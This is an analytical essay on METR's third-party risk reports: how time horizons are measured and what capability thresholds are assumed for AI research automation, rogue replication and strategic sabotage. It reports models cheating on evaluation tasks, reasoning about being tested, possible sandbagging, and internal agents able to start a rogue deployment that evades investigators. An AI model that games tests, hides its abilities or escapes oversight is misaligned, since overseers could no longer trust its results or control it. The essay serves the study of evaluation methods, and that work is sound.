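# How capable an AI must be to automate AI research, replicate on its own or sabotage its developer: the requirements assumed in third-party risk reports

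## Risk reports and the measurement of long tasks

A third-party risk report assesses whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe, and is written by an organisation that did not build the system. The main author of these reports is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, often before their release. From August 2025 on, METR judged that several models posed little risk of particular catastrophes, partly because those catastrophes seemed to require long, reliable, unsupervised work that the models could not do.

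That reasoning compares the capability requirement, which is the lowest level of ability an AI is assumed to need before a given threat becomes possible, with the level METR has measured in the model. For much of this period, METR's main measure was the length of the tasks the model could complete.

### Models, agents and three threats

A model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. To do a job on a computer, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it the task, then runs the commands it writes and returns the results until the model submits an answer. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Evaluators try to find the prompts, tools and computing budget that produce the agent's best performance. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look harmless.

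Test scores help assess risk only when combined with a threat model, which is a step-by-step description of how an AI could cause a given catastrophe. Three threats recur in METR's work.

AI research automation means AI doing AI research and development. METR is concerned that AI could speed up researchers more than tenfold compared with researchers without AI help, or lead to very rapid progress in another way. The resulting systems could do great harm if someone stole them or handled them carelessly.

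Rogue replication means that an AI acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of humans, while evading shutdown. The AI would have to do this in the real world, while fraud investigators and police try to find it.

Strategic sabotage means AI deliberately undermining its developer's research, evaluations, safety work or security. METR assessed it for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 but left it out of the report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, because METR had trouble deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover.

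### Who writes the reports, and on what terms

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, its dated list of publications. METR is funded by donations, but refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but it uses a good deal of free model access from these companies.

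Most of METR's reports concern a single model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of these between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer, and the other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, involved no company. METR also reviews the risk reports that developers write about themselves, and in 2026 it began to assess whole companies, including the unreleased models they use internally. One of these company-level assessments concerns the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026.

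The terms of access affect what METR can find out and publish. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had about ten days between first access to an early version and its first draft. On the eighth day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the final version and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, including whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning, and METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material and that it changed no conclusions as a result. But it concedes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to mistake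 the arrangement for formal oversight. The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June had the same terms and includes the same warning.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they use and monitor AI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any participant could also leave without announcement before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell from the report whether another company took part and withdrew. METR adds that it held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend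 and that had little bearing on its core assessment, and that its need for good working relationships affected smaller judgement calls.

When a report gives a verdict, it is usually short, conditional and limited to a named threat. For GPT-5, METR found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through research automation or rogue replication. It reached the same conclusion for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over the next six months, provided that trends held. In June 2026 METR wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. The *Frontier Risk Report* is less reassuring about rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission, for instance inside an AI company. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue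 deployment, though not the means to make it highly robust. In May 2026 METR (2026) also judged that the part of Anthropic's own risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

All of this depends on the companies' consent, and the law is only starting to change that. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois statute, signed in July 2026, that requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. The audits cover compliance, a narrower question than whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The same newsletter covers AVERI, an auditing body that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. AVERI backed the Illinois bill and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

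### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. AI benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems. Models were reaching the top score on them faster and faster, and results on one benchmark were hard to compare with results on another. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale that could measure both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could complete little more than a few words, and the agents of 2025. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes.

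The first ingredient is a stock of tasks. The original 170 came from three suites:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from one minute to about 30 hours long.
- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each of about eight hours.
- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds. Models from before 2023 failed everything longer than a minute, so without SWAA they would have had no place on the scale.

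Picking out the shell script from four file names, for example, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour when the programmer has to infer the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics processor that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program scores every task, so each has a definite criterion of success.

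METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR staff timed the SWAA steps. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow worker. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful timed attempt and counted every RE-Bench task as eight hours.

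METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current measurements, describes how AI agents then attempt the tasks. Staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a small development set. They then run the agent six independent times on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. Each run is scored as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance. Reviewers look for cheating, such as an agent finding the hidden answer, and count it as failure.

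What remains is to turn about a thousand passes and failures into one number. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the decline is fairly regular if one counts length in doublings, from one hour to two to four, and not in hours. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(log2 h - log2 t)))

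Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, p(t) is the probability that the agent completes it, and exp is the exponential function. The 50% time horizon h and the steepness b are fitted separately for each agent. A larger b means that success falls faster with each doubling of t. The difference log2 h - log2 t is the number of doublings from t to h. When t equals h, the difference is zero and exp(0) is 1, so p is one half, which is why h is the 50% point.

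Suppose the fit for some agent gives h = 120 minutes and b = 0.69. A 30-minute task lies two doublings below the horizon, so the exponent is -0.69 × 2 = -1.38, exp(-1.38) is about 0.25, and p is 1/1.25, or 80%. The agent's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. For an eight-hour task, two doublings above the horizon, the same arithmetic gives 20%. A second agent with the same h but b = 1.39 has an 80% horizon of 60 minutes, twice as long, although the headline figure for both agents, the 50% horizon, would be two hours.

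The fourfold gap in the first example is close to what METR finds. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 30 minutes. For threats in which a single mistake would ruin the AI's attempt, the horizon at a much higher success rate, such as 99%, would be more useful. On the first example's curve, the 99% horizon is little more than a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

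Every one of these numbers depends on elicitation. In preliminary tests on a roughly comparable set of tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different work.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take a human, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. Many short jobs do not add up to a long task, so by METR's definition a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only given what came before. The human in this comparison is a capable newcomer with no knowledge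 of the project, closer to a freelancer in the first week than to the engineer who wrote the code.

The 50% is also an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be far from it. GPT-5's horizon on the original suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

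### The 2026 revision

When Kwa and colleagues published, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at just under an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Those figures are now out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or openings for cheating. It also moved its tests to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

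METR then measured 14 models afresh. Five of them show the pattern, with 50% horizons in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | -57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon grew by more than half, though the model was the same, mainly because METR had changed the tasks, with some random variation between runs. A horizon therefore depends on the task suite as well as the agent. Most of the new estimates lay inside the old margins of error, which were wide. The trend also steepened, because estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with every 165 days on the old one.

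METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", and since May 2026 METR has attached a notice to its measurements that anything above 16 hours is unreliable. METR calculated about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol by its standard method but declined to call the figure robust. It now also relies on other evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists the evidence behind the capability findings of the *Frontier Risk Report*: six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure), and the companies' accounts of how they used agents internally. From these METR concluded that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify, but that they were markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

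## The argument from missing capability, premise by premise

METR's verdicts on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are inability arguments, meaning arguments that a model does not pose a threat because it lacks a capability the threat requires. The term comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines the basic claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This claim requires no assumptions about the model's goals. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers relied mainly on inability arguments at the time.

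METR's version has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The threat requires at least capability C.
2. The model measures at M.
3. Its near-term successors will reach at most M′.
4. The tests do not understate what the models can really do.
5. M′ is below C.
6. So the risk from this threat is low for now.

METR's reports contain a counterpart to each premise, though METR does not number its steps. Testing can partly establish M, and past trends provide some evidence about M′. C is harder to establish because it is a claim about what research, crime or sabotage requires in the real world, which no test of a model can settle.

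*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a demanding standard for such arguments. A red team, thinking like an attacker, works out how users or AI systems could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those plans could also do. The system must fail these tasks even after further training on them, and must keep failing as it learns or as developers modify it. METR built its tasks to measure general ability in software and research work. They are not proxies in this sense, so someone still has to judge what failing them implies about a particular catastrophe.

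### The August 2025 verdict on GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5. Besides the verdicts on research automation and rogue replication, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports METR's tentative conclusion that the model was unlikely to be able to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage further AI development. METR thought all these conclusions held "with some margin" and would probably remain true after some further incremental development.

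The main evidence was GPT-5's time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR judged this far from sufficient for any of the three threats. In its progress report for that summer, METR said that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a new checklist of assurances made its verdict firmer. The review covered 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). But human readers saw GPT-5 reason about being tested, and in one run it correctly identified the exact test environment. METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation, but thought current models were far from able to do so robustly and without detection.

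The premise about successors was the weakest. METR defined "incremental development" as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. A proportional gain would have taken GPT-5 to a time horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes. This definition limits future capability by stipulating how much it will grow, and it leaves unclear how many months the verdict will hold. In its next report, METR said that such forecasts should ideally start from inputs such as calendar time or computing power to avoid circularity, and it switched to a period of six months.

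Some kind of forecast is necessary because a model can start automating research or replicating inside the company before its release. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to take precautions would already have passed.

### Measured and projected capability in November 2025

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, M consists of the 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (METR's 95% confidence interval was 75 to 350 minutes) and the 80% horizon of about 30 minutes (9 to 80 minutes). These figures were in line with the trend and only a little above GPT-5's.

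To get M′, METR used a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. Each resample gave one estimate of the model's horizon and one of the rate at which OpenAI's horizons had been growing. METR projected each horizon forward at its paired rate, starting 60 days before the release in case OpenAI already had a similarly capable model in-house. For each future date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the resamples exceeded. For April 2026, this worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

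METR believed that most ways of making this projection would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as a working ceiling to leave more room. It had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. It later received private information that, in its view, justified 20 hours as a conservative bound, but outside readers cannot check this. The projection also assumes that the trend holds, and METR said that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break it.

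Later measurements suggest that the worst case was plausible. In a March 2026 analysis of its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best model it had measured. The comparison with the forecast is imperfect because the forecast covered OpenAI's models and used the older task suite. The estimate also falls to about seven hours without the publicly available tasks. Still, within four months the leading horizon was close to a value that was a 1-in-40 outcome for OpenAI under METR's method.

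### Whether the tests understated the model

An inability argument can hold if its tests overestimate the model's ability, but not if they underestimate it. METR treated its benchmark as a rough upper bound on real-world ability because agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems in its suite also made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that METR had seen no case in which benchmarks like time horizon significantly underestimated real capability in the areas of interest.

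That record came from earlier models, so METR also looked for ways in which it might have underestimated this one.

**Tools.** OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to use compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI credits compaction with much of the model's improvement on long hacking exercises. METR tried a simple scaffold with compaction. It seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, but METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks and had spent much less time refining the new one. According to the system card, METR's work may not have made full use of compaction. METR also gave the model its largest computing budget to date, 32 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

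An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers judged that 14 were real cheating. If those runs count as successes instead of failures, the 50% horizon rises to about 3 hours 50 minutes.

Seven tasks turned out to be ambiguous or to assume tools that the agent lacked. Excluding them raises the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rises by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models does not change.

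When METR applied the corrections for cheating and faulty tasks together, the estimate was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR said "still seems far from concerning". That is fair for the model itself but less clear for its successors. METR's worst case for April was 2.3 times the top of the original interval, and the same multiple of 17.4 hours is 40 hours, twice the ceiling. METR did not make this projection, and it should not be relied on because it gives the model credit for cheating. But it shows that the comfortable margin between M′ and 20 hours depends on scoring decisions.

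**Sandbagging.** METR examined 81 transcripts in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning was visible and found no sign that the model had considered deliberately underperforming. METR called this evidence weak and gave more weight to the results being in line with earlier models, other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations. It also argued that sophisticated sabotage was unlikely because the model was unreliable, with an 80% time horizon probably below two hours. This argument is nearly circular, because it uses the model's inability to defend the measurement of that inability. METR replied that its estimate of unreliability came mostly from previous models, whose results GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not have influenced. This reply depends on each new model resembling the last.

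OpenAI's assurances support several of these points. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results. If one of the statements about training or tools were false, METR's horizon estimate could be too low without any sign of it in METR's data. OpenAI also said that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and that humans kept some oversight when the model did security-critical tasks. Both would limit the model's chances to tamper with evidence, and a model with few chances would need more skill to do so.

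By June 2026, the way METR counted cheating could decide the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. Its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The choice changed Sol's horizon by a factor of 24, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered none of Sol's figures robust, so it based its verdict on automated research on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That reasoning has no usable M, and it can't show that a model is safe unless the state of the art is itself below the requirement. METR's more recent guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, separately covers alignment,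 whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating research, so a verdict no longer has to rest on inability alone.

### What kind of requirement 20 hours is

METR doesn't give a value for C, but claims that it is more than 20 hours. In OpenAI's summary, the activities needed for either threat "seem much harder than 20h tasks". This lower bound is enough for the argument, because if M′ is at most 20 hours and C is more than 20 hours, then M′ is below C. A lower bound is also much easier to defend than an exact figure.

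But a lower bound does not show how large the margin is. One more doubling after the forecast period would eliminate the margin if C were 25 hours, but if C were several thousand hours, the conclusion would hold for years at the same rate of growth. METR's "low risk" is consistent with both cases, so readers cannot tell from the report when the argument will stop working.

To support the bound, METR described what an agent at the ceiling would still fail to do. It would have less than an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or setting up a language-model service that survives hardware failures. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it would also fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert AI for a new board game. METR argued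 that a tenfold acceleration of research would probably need almost fully automated engineering, and that replication would need an AI to stay robust while people tried to catch it. METR judged that an agent with those weaknesses would probably manage neither.

This judgement is plausible, but METR never derives a number of hours from a threat. It also had little experience with tasks this long. Two of its five examples of 20-hour tasks were hypothetical, and the other three were still in development. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it together made five attempts at each of two such tasks, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game, and failed every time. METR noted that autumn that most of the tasks behind the horizon calculations took contractors eight hours or less. To see how high its scale could go, METR scored an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on every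 task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR therefore had not shown that its suite could detect an agent that had reached 20 hours.

An inability argument requires C to be necessary for the threat, so that an AI below C cannot carry it out, but C need not be sufficient. If an agent passes C, the argument no longer applies, but the agent may not be dangerous. It could have a 100-hour horizon in programming, for example, and still be useless at evading fraud checks. OpenAI makes this distinction explicitly for hacking, where it treats excellent results on its three tests as necessary but not sufficient for its "High" rating. The difficulty is that C must be necessary for every route to the harm. If an AI could cause the same harm by an easier method, C would be necessary only for the method evaluators had imagined. METR acknowledged in the November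 report that AI systems might contribute to a takeover without automating research or replicating, for example by sabotaging their developer.

The premises also treat C as a sharp line, but risk probably rises gradually. An agent with a 21-hour horizon differs little from one with a 19-hour horizon. An AI that speeds up research fourfold would fall short of METR's tenfold criterion and could still leave much less time for safety work. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still complete about 36% of 40-hour tasks if its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's does. A low success rate is a serious obstacle for an AI that loses everything at its first mistake, but not for one that can try again unnoticed, since ten independent attempts with a one-in-five chance of success each will produce at least one success 89% of the time.

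In practice, repeated attempts help less than they would if the runs were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. An agent that fails once at a task is therefore likely to fail again. Even so, a 50% horizon is a poor measure of the capability required for a threat that needs only one success in many attempts.

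A figure such as "20 hours" combines a task length, a 50% success rate and a set of operating conditions. The conditions are those of METR's task suite, which consists of self-contained problems, mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. According to a January 2026 piece for METR (2026), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held for an agent at the ceiling, its 20 hours would become 12 to 30 minutes. A threat that depends on work done through the screen could therefore require a far longer software horizon than the length of its tasks suggests.

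Conditions can also include people trying to stop the AI. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* defines an inability argument as one that holds even if no human tries to stop the system. METR's case on replication, by contrast, relies partly on the difficulty of evading investigators and police who would be looking for the AI. On a strict reading, C therefore depends on how good those defences are and could fall if they weakened, even if no model changed.

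### How much reliability changes the figure

The same January essay says that some work is worth handing over to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and some threats may require equally high success rates. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, but its figures imply one, given an assumption about how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

The simplest assumption is a constant failure rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, counted in the time a human would need. A long task is then a chain of short ones, all of which have to succeed. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

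p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability p is

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 80% success, ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. For 99%, ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 is 0.0145, or about 1/69. A 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which is 162 minutes, therefore implies an 80% horizon of 52 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 2.3 minutes.

METR measured an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with the 52 minutes predicted by a constant rate. The measurement's interval of 9 to 80 minutes includes both values, so this one model does not refute the constant rate. But a wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is normal. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts about three times.

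METR's logistic curve can match both measured values, 50% success at 162 minutes and 80% at 30 minutes. Each halving of the task length adds the steepness b to the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Going from 162 minutes to 30 takes 2.43 halvings and raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, so b is ln 4 / 2.43, or 0.57. Reaching 99% success, which means odds of 99 to 1, takes ln 99 / 0.57, or about 8.06, halvings from 162 minutes. On this curve, the task length for 99% success is therefore 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds.

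The table adds a third curve, the Weibull, which extends the constant-rate curve with one parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall over time. The last column applies each curve to an agent at METR's ceiling, assuming the curve's shape stays the same.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon were 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, matched to 2h42m | 52 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 17 minutes |
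| Logistic, matched to 2h42m and 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 36 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
| Weibull, matched to 2h42m and 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 seconds | 2.2 minutes |

On any of these curves, an agent at the ceiling would be highly reliable only on short jobs. If a threat really needs 99% reliability over long stretches of work, this makes METR's conclusion stronger than the 20-hour figure suggests. However, the conversion between 99% and 50% horizons is uncertain. If a threat required 99% success on one-hour tasks, the equivalent 50% horizon would be 69 hours under a constant failure rate and about 270 hours on the logistic curve. METR found that horizons have doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, and at that pace the two values are more than eight months apart.

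Neither curve gives a reliable figure at 99%. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, and every AI model's fitted failure rate fell as tasks went on. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant rate as a description of the data. A falling rate implies that agents do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and better on very long ones. The logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but on the full data the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible a priori, but he concludes that the data are not enough to choose between them.

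The logistic curve also has only two parameters, so a few failures on trivial tasks can change the whole curve. METR tested this in March 2026 by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to recent models' results lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If the standard method overstates the 50% horizon, an inability argument that relies on it errs on the side of caution. But if the method understates the 80% horizon, it makes agents look less reliable than they are, and METR used that unreliability as evidence that they were safe.

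The January essay estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to measure the 99% horizon directly, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled or broken. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show how an agent's risk of failure changes during one long operation. METR's data come from different tasks, some of which are harder than others of the same length. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if each task had its own constant failure rate, the average over all of them would look like a falling rate. Zhao shows that when a logistic curve's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a constant, rising or falling failure rate within each task. The ratio for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 0.19,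 so its curve is compatible with all three. The difference would matter a great deal to an AI trying to stay undetected for months, because each week it survived would make the next one safer if the rate were falling and more dangerous if it were rising.

Evaluators also cannot simply test the short steps of an operation and multiply the success rates. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao asked for either a given number of steps or twice as many. The models were less accurate on the same opening steps in the longer task.

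## How the requirements are estimated

In November 2025 METR judged that research automation and rogue replication both needed a time horizon of more than 20 hours. Other researchers have given figures for automated coding or research ranging from one working month to ten working years. Some relied on experience with AI agents, and others on forecasting models, surveys, simulation or breaking the work into steps. Every method involves a guess, though some make the guess easier to find and test. Of these figures, only METR's bound covers rogue replication, and none covers strategic sabotage.

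### Experience with working agents

To set its bound, METR drew on the experience of people who test agents and see failures that a score does not capture. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the same kind of judgement in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which suggests that AI research might start to speed up substantially once models reach one-month horizons.

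Nobody can check these judgements yet, because no AI has clearly crossed one of the thresholds. The nearest test is how well similar people predict capabilities. On 14 January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog whose author now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026. A month later, the author thought the software engineering forecasts were already much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its author's estimate of the ratio between 50% horizons on easily verified software tasks and those on METR's suite from about 4 to about 20, and calls a ratio well above 100 plausible. Two cases can't establish a bias, but both authors underestimated AI, which is the dangerous direction for an inability argument.

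The ratio of 20 also makes "one month" ambiguous. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and 20 times that is 240 hours, more than the 160 hours in a working month. If the ratio applied to that model, the model would meet a one-month requirement on easily verified programming but fall short by a factor of 13 on METR's suite. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a requirement in hours is hard to interpret unless it specifies the kind of task.

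### Breaking the work into steps

A more explicit method is to list what an AI would have to do and ask which part is hardest. For replication, the list would include obtaining money and computers and avoiding shutdown. In the most detailed attempt, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

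They started from an AI that matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour research problems, and listed what it would still lack. For each gap they estimated how many months of progress would close it at the 2024 pace. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did the same. These are the median estimates:

| Ability still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
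|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Sufficient speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

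Task length accounts for less than half of the total in every column, and only about a sixth in FutureSearch's. The FutureSearch forecasters considered the lack of feedback a larger obstacle. By any of these estimates, a model could reach the required task length and still be a year or more from the milestone.

The table shows where the forecasters disagree, and each gap has a milestone that someone could in principle observe. But Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data only for task length and for cost and speed. They estimated the other gaps much less rigorously, often from intuition.

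Estimating the requirement from the hardest step can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an operation has ten steps, the AI gets one attempt at each, and failures are independent. With 80% success at every step, the whole operation succeeds 11% of the time. A 50% chance of overall success would require about 93% at each step, so an estimate based on the hardest step alone would be too low. If the evaluators overlooked an easier route, their estimate would instead be too high.

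### The horizon parameter in forecasting models

Forecasters who extrapolate METR's trend must choose the horizon that would indicate the capability they are forecasting. In a second, simpler method, Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the 80% horizon on METR's suite at which a superhuman coder would exist, ignoring speed and cost. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months (about 240 hours), with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two years. Lifland's was ten years (about 20,000 hours), with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. All durations are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

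Lifland judged that an AI that could fairly consistently do real six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon of less than a week was highly unlikely to be enough. Lifland then multiplied the six months by 20 to convert them to METR's scale. One reason was that real projects often give poorer feedback than METR's tasks do. Another was that the people METR timed were competent but not the best available, and were new to the code. On problems from METR's own code repositories, such newcomers had taken 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew the code. Lifland also saw METR's sometimes unrealistically strict scoring as a reason to lower the figure.

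Jurkovic made no such conversion. The people METR timed fail many long tasks, so by METR's method they would have a horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI might therefore outperform humans at many coding tasks once it reached a 90-minute horizon. Jurkovic thought a one-month horizon would probably let it automate large parts of AI research with a little human input. The best models passed 90 minutes during 2025 and companies still needed their programmers, so the comparison with METR's timed workers is a weak guide to when coding will be fully automated.

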